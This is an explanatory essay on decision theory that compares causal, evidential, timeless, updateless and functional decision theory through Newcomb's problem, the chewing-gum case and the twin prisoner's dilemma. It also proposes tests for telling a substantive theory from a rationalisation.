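# How to judge whether an unusual decision theory has substance

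## Newcomb's problem and the dispute it started

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. Its usual rule is to weight each possible outcome by its probability and take the act that does best on average. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, two reasonable ways of applying that rule give opposite answers. The disagreement helped to separate causal decision theory from evidential decision theory. It later led some writers to look for a theory better than either, and they developed timeless, updateless and functional decision theory.

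The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you came in, a predictor with a good record studied you and predicted your choice. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it expected you to take both, it left that box empty. You know all this, including that nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

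| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists conditions of Newcomb's problem that usually go unstated: you play only once, you care only about the money, the predictor is as accurate about one-boxers as about two-boxers, and nothing you know about yourself gives you reason to think it more or less accurate in your case. Stories about the problem often break the last condition by accident. In one that Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. At that point most one-boxers would take the visible $1,000 too, so the story no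 longer presents the original puzzle.

### The two arguments

The case for two-boxing compares the rows of the table one column at a time. Whatever the predictor expected, you end up $1,000 richer with both boxes than with one. This is an application of the dominance principle. Write u(A, S) for the utility of doing act A when the world is in state S (utility is a number for how much you value an outcome, and here it can simply be dollars). Act A dominates act B if

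u(A, S) > u(B, S) for every state S,

and the principle is to choose the dominant act, provided that your choice has no causal influence on which state obtains. Without the proviso the principle leads to silly results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His error is to forget that studying affects whether he passes. Taking the second box has no effect on what is in the first.

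One-boxers point out that if the predictor is reliable, nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, and nearly everyone who takes only the opaque box leaves with $1 million. Your choice is strong evidence about what the predictor expected, and so about what is in the opaque box.

One-boxers can also dispute the table. If the columns are instead "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and neither act dominates. Many readers of *Scientific American* made a similar argument after Martin Gardner described the problem in his column there in 1973. Gardner's follow-up column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), consists largely of Nozick's comments on their letters. Two-boxers answer that the columns should be things you can't influence. You can't influence what the box holds, but whether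 the prediction comes true is partly up to you, since you are about to fulfil or falsify it.

### Expected utility, two ways

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by a probability. The dispute is over which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each state conditional on your doing the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

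Causal decision theory (CDT) grants that an act can be evidence about things it does not cause, but leaves that evidence out when it evaluates the act. In the version that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1981, the sum runs over hypotheses K about how the things you care about depend causally on what you do, and each hypothesis keeps the probability it had before you considered any particular act:

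U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Other versions replace P(K) with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case", and give the same answer as Lewis's version in Newcomb's problem. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the causal theory in 1978, said that V measures how welcome the news of the act would be and U measures how much good the act would do.

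Now the numbers. Let R be the predictor's accuracy. If you take one box, the million is there with probability R. If you take both, it is there only when the predictor has made a mistake, with probability 1 − R. So for EDT

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and one-boxing comes out ahead when R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005.

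| Accuracy R | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT therefore recommends taking only one box even when the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin flip. The cutoff for accuracy depends on the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the larger prize were only ten times the smaller.

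For CDT, let p be your probability that the million is in the box. You cannot affect this now, so the same p goes into both sums:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever p is, and it does not depend on R. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing whether the predictor is right half the time or 99.99% of the time. Some of Gardner's readers mistook this for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick, himself a two-boxer, replied that people who accept the dominance argument fully expect to find the opaque box empty. They still think taking both boxes is right, because if the opaque box is empty, taking it alone would leave them with nothing.

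People who haven't studied decision theory probably don't follow either formula. Nozick assumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal, also a two-boxer, thinks many people would still take one. But anyone who takes both boxes at 60% and only one at 99.9% violates EDT in the first case and CDT in the second, at least if they value money in proportion to its amount.

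### How opinion divides

In the first 148 letters to Gardner, 89 readers favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or said the situation was impossible.

Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way, towards two boxes. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, a large 2020 poll of academic philosophers, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the rest gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. A forum post that breaks the figures down by field, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives 73% for two boxes and 21% for one among 48 decision theorists.

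Forty-eight people is a small sample, and the result would be hard to interpret even with a larger one. Studying the subject may reveal the force of the causal argument, or people who already find the argument compelling may be more likely to study the subject. The post's author is a one-boxer who calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the fields of philosophy by how much money their members would make. A two-boxer would reject that way of ranking them, whatever the results.

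### Where evidential theory looks wrong

EDT supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it seems to give the wrong answer in a family of medical cases. In the best known, the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless. A lesion (in some versions a gene) disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Suppose you enjoy smoking. Giving it up would do nothing for your health, since you either have the lesion already or you don't. But smoking is evidence that you have it, so under EDT you should avoid smoking.

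Since smoking really does cause cancer, the example pulls against what everyone knows. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, swaps in chewing gum and a fatal throat abscess. People with a gene called CGTA tend to chew gum and tend to die of abscesses, but the gum itself gives some protection:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

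Chewing is the dominant act. To see what EDT makes of it one also needs to know how common the gene is in each group. (Yudkowsky's overall death rates, 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, cannot be averages of the table, so the following frequencies are invented for the calculation.) Suppose that 90% of chewers have the gene and 10% of non-chewers do. Then

P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 ≈ 0.81

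P(death | don't chew) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20

An EDT agent who uses these figures doesn't chew the gum and so loses its protection. A CDT agent uses the same probability of having the gene, g, for both chewing and not chewing. Chewing then lowers the chance of death by 0.10 × g + 0.03 × (1 − g), which is between 3 and 10 percentage points, so the agent chews.

Nozick described a similar case, in which a man may have inherited a fatal disease together with a taste for scholarship. The man considers becoming a baseball player instead of an academic because that would be a sign that he is healthy. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it was one of his reasons for keeping the causal proviso in the dominance principle. Some of Gardner's readers wanted to restrict dominance to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. But the dominance argument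 for the man doing what he enjoys still looks good, even though his disease is not probabilistically independent of his career.

Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". The gene presumably works by making people want gum. You can notice whether you have the craving, and once you have taken it into account, chewing is no further evidence about your genes. So an EDT agent who knows whether she has the craving will chew after all. This helps only to the extent that the gene works through something she can notice. It is also a problem for one-boxers, because, as Yudkowsky notes, its proponents believe that the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

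### Causal graphs

These problems can be drawn as causal graphs, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each node has a table giving the probability of its values for each combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. You can then work out what follows from an act in two ways. You can observe it, which means updating the probabilities of its causes and of their other effects. Or you can intervene on it, which means deleting every arrow into the act's node, setting the node to the value you want, and recalculating only what lies downstream. In the chewing-gum graph, arrows run from the gene to the gum, from the gene to the abscess and from the gum to the abscess. Observing that someone chews raises the probability of the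 gene. Intervening to make them chew leaves the gene's probability unchanged and slightly lowers the risk of an abscess. EDT evaluates your act as an observation, and CDT evaluates it as an intervention.

Newcomb's problem has a very similar graph, with one extra node for the prediction. Your state of mind when the predictor studied you causes both your choice and, through the prediction, the money you receive, just as the gene causes both the chewing and the abscess. Your choice also has an arrow to the money, as the gum has to the abscess, but none to the prediction. Intervening on the choice cuts its link with your earlier state of mind and leaves the prediction unchanged. Causal theorists therefore generally see no important difference between the two problems, and someone who wants to take one box *and* chew the gum cannot justify both with either standard reading of these graphs.

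### The search for a third theory

Many people want both answers. Nozick asked them what difference between the two kinds of case makes it right to follow dominance in one and wrong in the other. He added that a clear case does not by itself settle an unclear one, since whatever makes the second case harder might also be a reason to decide it differently.

Yudkowsky distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum case by asking what an agent would do if it could bind itself irrevocably in advance. Even a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. It would have no similar reason to swear off gum, since the gene was there from the start. This difference is real, but a two-boxer can accept it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, causal theorists may grant that it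 is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box while denying that one-boxing is rational at the time of choice.

Yudkowsky tried to get both answers from one principle with timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarizes it in one sentence, roughly as choosing as though you controlled the output of the computation you are running, which the predictor may also have run. Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, when Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own theory soon. Under UDT, you follow the policy that looked best before you made any observations. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory (FDT), an umbrella theory under which you choose the output of your decision function that would lead to the best result.

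These theories were designed to recommend one-boxing and chewing the gum, so the fact that they do is not much evidence that they are true. A clever enough person could probably construct a formal principle for almost any pair of answers. It is also hard to see what other evidence could support them. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that our intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the issue between the causal and evidential theories. Those intuitions will also do little to support a new theory that differs from both only in strange cases.

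A theory is not defective just because its authors wanted to protect a particular verdict. Causal decision theorists wanted to protect one too, and causal decision theory is none the worse for it. A theory has substance if it gives definite verdicts, can be checked in ways its authors do not control, and can do things that older theories cannot. If it only reproduces the verdicts its authors started with, it is a rationalisation.

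## Deciding what a decision theory is supposed to do

People want decision theories for different jobs. A theory can be a *criterion* that sorts acts into rational and irrational ones, a *procedure* that people follow when they choose, or a *design* for an agent that somebody will build, such as a trading program. A theory may do one of these jobs well and another badly, so judging it requires first settling which job is at issue.

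In chess, the criterion of success is checkmating the opponent's king. To play well, you also need a procedure, which for most people consists of rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early and valuing a rook above a bishop. The philosopher William MacAskill gives this example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). A player who ignores every rule of thumb but gives checkmate has still won, and the definition of checkmate is not flawed just because it offers little help in choosing a third move. Designing a chess program raises further questions, because the programmer can use methods that no human could carry out but has to consider processing speed and memory.

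### How a theory can pass at one job and fail at another

Causal theorists hold that CDT is the correct criterion, so they think you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But they can still have reason to build a machine that takes only one. Suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy will inspect your machine tomorrow and then fill the boxes, and the machine will choose next week. What you build affects the prediction, so that effect counts under CDT when you evaluate the design. A machine that takes one box will collect $990,000 on average, and a machine that takes both will collect $11,000. A causal theorist should therefore build the one-boxer, while believing that it will act irrationally next week when it leaves the extra $1,000 behind. If the predictor has already inspected the blueprints and filled the boxes, the same theorist should build a two-boxer.

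The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who accepts CDT, drew the same distinction for people in an October 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She said that precommitting today to follow EDT is a different act from taking one box tomorrow.

Neither theory would be much use as a decision procedure, because working out the expected utility of every available act across every possible state of the world would take years. MacAskill uses rough rules of thumb instead of running CDT, EDT or FDT, and is "very glad of it".

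Greaves has also used the standard decision theories to evaluate beliefs, which is not their usual purpose. Suppose you see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are around the corner, and they can read your mind. If you are certain that the first child is there, each of the ten will toss a coin to decide whether to come out. If you are certain that she isn't there, all ten will come. You want your beliefs to be as accurate as possible, and the penalty for each is the square of its distance from the truth. (This is a common scoring rule; Greaves speaks only of marks for accuracy.) If you believe your eyes, your best option is to give each of the other children a probability of 0.5, for a total penalty of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If you disbelieve your eyes, the penalty is 1 for the child in front of you and 0 for the other ten. A causal theory of rational belief would recommend disbelieving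 your eyes, which is absurd. Greaves found that the other decision theories she adapted for beliefs did not match our idea of rational belief either.

When a decision theory is meant as a design for an agent, the range of situations the agent will meet matters a great deal. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*, a forum post, warns that the best algorithm to run may depend on more than the problems TDT was meant to solve. For instance, real predictors will predict some algorithms better than others. A predictor might be right 99% of the time about a machine with the fixed rule "take one box", but only 70% of the time about a machine that reasons at length before making the same choice. The first machine would then average $990,000 and the second $700,000, although both take one box.

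### Acts, policies and agents

MacAskill uses the term *evaluative focal point* for the kind of thing a theory evaluates. Decision theories usually evaluate acts, but one can also evaluate policies, characters, motives or beliefs.

The choice of focal point can change the answer even when nobody disputes the probabilities. Abram Demski, who defends UDT in a comment on MacAskill's essay, wants to evaluate choices by the probabilities you had at the outset. MacAskill objects with a choice of sandwiches. Say you were 70% confident that you would prefer avocado to hummus, and have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. If the sandwich you like is worth 10 to you and the other is worth 4, then by the original probabilities

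avocado scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

hummus scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

and avocado still looks better, although you now know that you like hummus more. Demski's answer is that the thing to evaluate is a policy. By the same original probabilities, the policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to like scores 10, and it tells you to have the hummus. Here the best policy agrees with ordinary reasoning from what you now know. In some problems with predictors it doesn't, and those are the problems people argue about.

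A theory can evaluate one thing directly, by its consequences, and other things only indirectly. Rule-consequentialism evaluates sets of rules by their consequences, and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so a right act need not have the best consequences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys some arguments of this kind for sticking to a plan you would now prefer to drop. They first evaluate ways of deliberating, then defend acting on a beneficial one even against your present preferences. The step from the way of deliberating to the act needs its own defence, because you can agree that it is good to be someone who keeps promises and still doubt that you should keep a promise when keeping it will only cause harm.

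### The dispute over the purpose of functional decision theory

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear what FDT is supposed to evaluate. Sometimes they compare how much utility each theory's followers get. Elsewhere they consider how people would do on average if they faced the same dilemma repeatedly, or how someone would fare in other possible worlds. MacAskill thinks they most often ask which theory would bring an agent the most utility over a lifetime. That is a question about decision procedures, whereas philosophers offer CDT and EDT as criteria of rational choice. If MacAskill is right, treating the three theories as rivals makes little sense.

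The value of a procedure also depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares think you would be delighted to hear that your daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that in a world where people burn FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed a different theory.

His own proposal, *global expected utility theory*, applies one standard to every focal point. The right act, character or rule is the one that maximises expected utility. He applies the theory to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. On the causal version of the theory, defecting is the right act, but being a cooperative person may still be right, for instance because other people can tell what you are like and treat you accordingly.

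Some defenders of FDT reply that there is only one question. They argue that what makes a decision good can't depend on whether a brain or a computer makes it, just as arithmetic is the same for people and for calculators. They add that a causal theorist who could rewrite her own dispositions would have reason to stop following CDT, and they count this against CDT as a criterion as well as a procedure. Many causal theorists agree that she would have reason to stop, and would not build a machine that always follows CDT. But they think a criterion can be true even if, by its own standard, people shouldn't use it to make decisions. MacAskill gives the example of utilitarianism, which could be true even if learning that it was true made some people do less good.

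The reply about brains and computers is correct, but with either one you can still evaluate an act separately from whatever produces it. To treat these as one question, defenders of FDT must also claim that an act is rational exactly when the best procedure would produce it. Some academic philosophers hold similar views, called "success-first" decision theory. This claim is a criterion, so it does compete with CDT. It conflicts with another plausible principle, that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse, and much of the dispute is about which of the two to give up.

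Demski grants that FDT is vague, partly by design, because it was an umbrella term for a family of theories. He thinks UDT illustrates the main points more concretely. Greaves was more sceptical in 2018. She was open to new theories, and mentioned with interest the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark" theory, a rival to both CDT and EDT. But she thought nobody had written up TDT, UDT or FDT as precisely, and that they might be only "intriguing ideas" that could one day lead to a rigorous alternative. Such ideas may be well worth pursuing, but they can't yet serve as a criterion.

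### Making a vague concept exact

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one *explication*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, you first clarify the old concept with examples and state what you need the new one for. You then judge the new concept by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity, all of which are matters of degree. The similarity can be quite loose. For example, biologists were right to stop counting whales as fish, as people once did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example, the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet". It excluded Pluto, kept the other eight planets and was much clearer than earlier usage.

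Expected utility is an explication, or more exact replacement, of the everyday idea of the sensible thing to do. CDT and EDT both stay close to that idea, since they agree with common sense and with each other about nearly all ordinary choices. A new theory may overturn a familiar verdict, as biologists did when they stopped classifying whales as fish, but it should offer some advantage in return. It is harder to make the newer theories exact. For example, the rule "Choose as though you controlled the output of your computation" is inexact until somebody explains what else counts as running that computation.

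A fruitful concept leads to general statements that nobody put into it. In Newcomb's problem, let s be the smaller prize, L the larger and R the predictor's accuracy. EDT recommends one-boxing exactly when

R > 1/2 + s / (2L)

which gives the cutoff for any pair of prizes. Nobody has to consult an intuition about each pair. Simplicity mattered least to Carnap, who used it to choose between explications that were equally good in other respects.

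Carnap did not think a concept has a single correct explication. Scientists who say that some data "confirm" a hypothesis may mean that it is probable given the data, or only that the data make it more probable than it was. Carnap separated these meanings and so blocked an argument that every statement confirms every other. Similarly, an act's value might have two meanings, its value as news (V) and its value as a cause (U). But someone facing the two boxes still needs to know which quantity to use when choosing.

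The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that if you replace the concept in which someone posed a philosophical problem, you "change the subject" instead of solving the problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once you state them precisely. MacAskill's complaint about FDT resembles Strawson's objection, because a theory of the best policy may not answer a question about the best act. Carnap's answer doesn't help much here, because Newcomb's problem is already stated fairly precisely and the disagreement persists when both sides write down their formulas.

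### Treating a theory as a model

Scientists often learn from equations they know are false. *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (Williamson 2018) describes a model of foxes and rabbits in which populations change continuously, as if there could be 199.5 rabbits. The model ignores the rabbits' food supply and the differences between individual foxes, but it still correctly predicts some general features of how predator and prey populations rise and fall. Williamson thinks philosophers should use such models more.

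Newcomb's problem works well as a model of this kind. You can vary the accuracy and the prizes, as in the formula above, and see what changes. But this only teaches you something if the definitions are precise. Williamson notes that if they are vague, you have to guess how the model behaves from the philosophical instincts it was meant to test. This is a particular risk when a theory's authors already favour one-boxing, because they can interpret any vague definition in a way that gives the answer they wanted, probably without noticing.

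Williamson also gives critics a reason not to abandon a theory at the first counterexample, since they may have misjudged the counterexample. If the tickle defence is right, for example, EDT does recommend smoking in the smoking lesion problem, and anyone who rejected EDT because of that case made a mistake. In model-building, people give up a model when they have a better one, which should reproduce the old model's successes. FDT should therefore match CDT wherever CDT is clearly right, as well as give the desired answer in Newcomb's problem.

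However, saying "it's only a model" could excuse almost any bad verdict. The excuse works better for a procedure or a design, where occasional errors may be tolerable, than for a criterion. Even so, *Idealisations in normative models* (2013) argues that many supposed norms of rationality, including norms of decision theory, are just simplifying idealisations, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible. Engineers know roughly when that assumption will fail. A decision theorist who appeals to idealisation should be able to say roughly when theirs will fail too.

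### What formalisation gains and hides

Formal notation forces people to state things that ordinary language lets them leave out. For example, you can't draw the table for Newcomb's problem without deciding what the columns are, and the dominance argument depends on that decision. Hansson (2007), in *La formalización en la filosofía*, the Spanish translation of an essay from 2000, counts this explicitness among the main benefits of formalisation. Another is that it can produce unexpected results. In the theory of how to give up a belief, many logicians disliked a postulate called "recovery", which requires that you get all your old beliefs back if you restore the one you gave up. Hansson tried replacing it with an apparently weaker principle, that you should not lose beliefs unnecessarily, but the two turned out to be equivalent given the theory's other postulates.

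Hansson also lists ways in which formalisation misleads. One is false unification, where a single symbol covers things that differ. The R in Newcomb's problem can do this. Let R₁ be the predictor's accuracy about people who take one box and R₂ its accuracy about people who take both. EDT then recommends one-boxing when

R₁ + R₂ > 1 + s / L

Suppose a predictor always predicts that people will take one box. If 95% of people do, it is right 95% of the time. But R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0, so the inequality fails and EDT recommends taking both boxes, which you would miss if you used only one symbol for accuracy.

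A formal system can also create puzzles of its own. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory. People facing real moral dilemmas don't reason this way, and Hansson thinks logicians should choose a system without this quirk and study the dilemma itself. He suggests measuring a formalism's usefulness by the ratio between two kinds of discussion it provokes, those of general philosophical interest and those that make sense only inside the formalism.

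The ratio will depend on what the theory is for. Demski mentions the difficulties that arise when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. These are practical problems for someone designing such a program, but someone who wants a criterion for human choices might reasonably regard them as artefacts of the formalism, unless they turn out to affect human choices too.

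### Substance, rationalisation and the tests

Hansson compares formal philosophy to physics before Galileo, when scholars had mathematical models but did not use them to predict measurements. No measurement can show whether one-boxing is rational, so a decision theory needs some other check. The definitions of substance and rationalisation take this into account.

The three requirements for *substance* (definite verdicts, outside checks and work that older theories cannot do) apply to a theory in a given job, so a theory may have substance as a design but not as a criterion. A *rationalisation* has no independent check on the verdicts that its authors chose beforehand. One example is the rule "take one box if a reliable predictor has filled the boxes, and otherwise do what CDT recommends," which tells you to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to chew the gum in Yudkowsky's medical case.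 The rule is simple and fairly exact, but it only records two preferences about two cases.

Some theories are neither substantive nor rationalisations. A restatement of CDT in new notation might pass every check and still be redundant, and a promising sketch may be too incomplete to check. A theory can also stop being a rationalisation without a change to its content, if people test it on new cases and it does well.

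TDT and UDT developed largely outside academic philosophy, partly in forum posts, and their authors wanted to vindicate one-boxing. Neither fact shows that the theories are false, but the second affects how much the one-boxing verdict supports them. Suppose you think a new theory has a one in ten chance of being right. If its authors made sure that it would recommend one-boxing, it would do so whether or not it was right, so the verdict should leave your estimate unchanged. Now suppose someone applies the theory to a case its authors never considered, in which you have independent grounds for preferring one answer. If a correct theory would give that answer 90% of the time and an incorrect one 30% of the time, a success triples the odds that the theory is right. Three unrelated successes raise those odds from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning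 applies equally to a theory from a philosophy journal. An author's motives do give you a reason to ask how many earlier versions they discarded because the verdicts came out wrong.

Six tests follow from the definitions:

| Test | What to find out | Typical sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the theory is a criterion, a procedure or a design | Its defenders switch jobs when they meet an objection |
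| Definition | Whether people with different intuitions would derive the same verdict from it | They have to guess what it implies |
| Cases | Whether it gives acceptable verdicts in cases that did not shape it | Each new case needs a new exception |
| Performance | Whether its followers do better by a measure chosen in advance | The measure already assumes that the theory is right |
| Redundancy | Whether an older theory with precommitment would do the same work | The new theory changes only the vocabulary |
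| Real instances | Whether its verdict differs from older theories' in situations that people or machines actually face | The only examples are stipulated ones |

A decision theory's purpose comes first because it determines how much the other tests matter. The designer of a machine that will never meet a predictor can ignore a bad verdict in Newcomb's problem, but someone proposing a criterion of rational choice cannot, because a criterion has to cover every possible choice, including ones nobody will ever face.

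## How timeless, updateless and functional decision theory reach a verdict

Before you can test a decision theory, you have to be able to take a description of a problem and work out which choice the theory recommends. To apply EDT, you need a table of outcomes and some probabilities, and for CDT you also need an account of what causes what. The newer theories also need a way to represent that a predictor or a copy may have gone through the same reasoning as you. Yudkowsky does this for TDT by adding a node to the causal graph.

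### A node for the computation

Suppose a factory sets two calculators to multiply 678 by 987, then ships one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. You have inspected both transistor by transistor but haven't done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a probability of 50%.

An ordinary causal graph gives the wrong probabilities here. If neither of two events affects the other, and you know everything about their common causes, the graph makes your remaining uncertainty about them independent. You would then assign a 25% probability to the Mongolian calculator showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. At that probability, a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25 to you, but you wouldn't pay ten cents for it, because you know that both calculators will show the same number.

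Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents your uncertainty about the arithmetic. Yudkowsky claims only that a graph with this node gives the probabilities you would bet on, not that numbers exist somewhere and act on calculators. The node has to stand for a *computation*, meaning an algorithm with all its inputs filled in. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose result depends on the number you give it, while 678 × 987 is a computation with a single result.

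Yudkowsky next treats a decision as the result of a computation. Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. a predictor copies him, runs the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Someone who had inspected Andy's program but couldn't tell what he would choose would still expect him and the copy to choose alike. So the graph needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices.

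A causal theorist watching the game would also expect the two choices to match. But if he takes Andy's place, under CDT he treats his own act as cut off from its causes, so he considers possibilities in which he takes one box and his copy takes two. Under TDT, the player and the onlooker use the same graph.

### The procedure

To run TDT on a problem:

1. Draw the causal graph and enter what you already know, including your own beliefs and desires.
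2. Add a node for the output of the computation you are now running.
3. Draw arrows from this node to your act and to every other process that runs or models the computation.
4. Set the node to one of its possible outputs. Leave everything upstream of it alone and recalculate everything downstream.
5. Work out the expected utility, do the same for the other outputs, and choose the output that scores highest.

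*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has a formula for this. In the notation used above for CDT and EDT, you choose the A with the highest value of

Σ P(this computation outputs A □→ O | everything else) × u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The symbol □→ means "if it were the case that … then it would be the case that …", and you evaluate it by setting the node as in step 4.

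It matters that the agent *sets* the node instead of reasoning about why it might have that value. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a 2009 forum post by Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an example from Gary Drescher. An agent knows that it always picks the best act available. Act 6 is worth 6, act 7 is worth 7, and so on. Having found that act 7 is worth 7, the agent considers act 6 and wrongly concludes: "If I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least 7, since I always pick the best." The agent avoids this mistake by cutting its output off from whatever normally determines it, so that it can suppose a different output without inferring anything about how good the acts are. A CDT agent also avoids the mistake, but it makes the cut at its physical act, which is further downstream and has no arrow to the predictor's copy.

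### Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the computation to your act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from the act and the contents to the money you receive. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, setting the node gives

output "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

output "both boxes": 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

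so a TDT agent takes one box. Your act has no influence on the past in this graph. The act and the prediction are both downstream of the computation, and for that reason you recalculate them together.

The predictor doesn't need to run an exact copy of you. It may be able to take a short cut, as the mathematician Gauss is supposed to have done as a schoolboy when he added up the numbers from 1 to 100 without going through them one by one. Or it might simulate Andy in a million rooms with walls of slightly different colours and find that he takes one box in 99.9% of them. For a predictor that can make mistakes, Yudkowsky still draws the arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability that the two will match. The 0.99 above is such a probability.

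EDT gives the same figures for Newcomb's problem. The two theories differ over the chewing gum, where the gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses. In this story, only your brain runs or models your decision computation. The only arrow from the computation goes to the chewing, and the gene is not downstream of it.

Suppose you notice that you crave gum, and you conclude that you have a 90% chance of carrying the gene. That is something you know about your initial state, so you enter it in step 1 and it stays at 90% whichever output you consider:

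output "chew": 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 ≈ 0.81 chance of death

output "don't chew": 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.90 chance of death

A TDT agent therefore chews, as a CDT agent does. The earlier figure for not chewing under EDT was only 0.20 because, in that calculation, the probability of the gene changed with the act.

Yudkowsky also considers a more complicated graph, in which people with the gene run one decision computation and people without it run another. The gene determines which computation you run but not what that computation outputs, just as buying a different calculator doesn't change the product of 678 and 987. If you run the carriers' computation and set its output to "don't chew", every other carrier gives up gum too. Avoiding gum is then no longer a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers die.

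### The Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin

The police arrest you and an exact copy of you and hold you in separate cells. Each of you can confess or stay silent, and each cares only about their own sentence. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives these terms:

| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| You stay silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| You confess | 0 years | 5 years |

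A CDT agent starts from some probability q that the twin confesses and uses it for both options:

confess: 5q years

stay silent: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 10 = 1 + 9q years

Confessing is shorter by 1 + 4q years whatever q is. Since the twin reasons in the same way, they both serve 5 years.

A TDT agent draws arrows from a single computation to both choices. If the output is "stay silent", both stay silent and serve 1 year. If it is "confess", both confess and serve 5. The agent stays silent. It also stays silent if the twin is an imperfect copy, as long as the copy is good enough. Let r be the probability that the twin's choice matches the output, whichever output that is. Then

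output "stay silent": r × 1 + (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 9r years

output "confess": r × 5 + (1 − r) × 0 = 5r years

and silence gives the shorter expected sentence when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. An EDT agent that gives the match the same probability gets these figures too.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses money instead of prison terms. Each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

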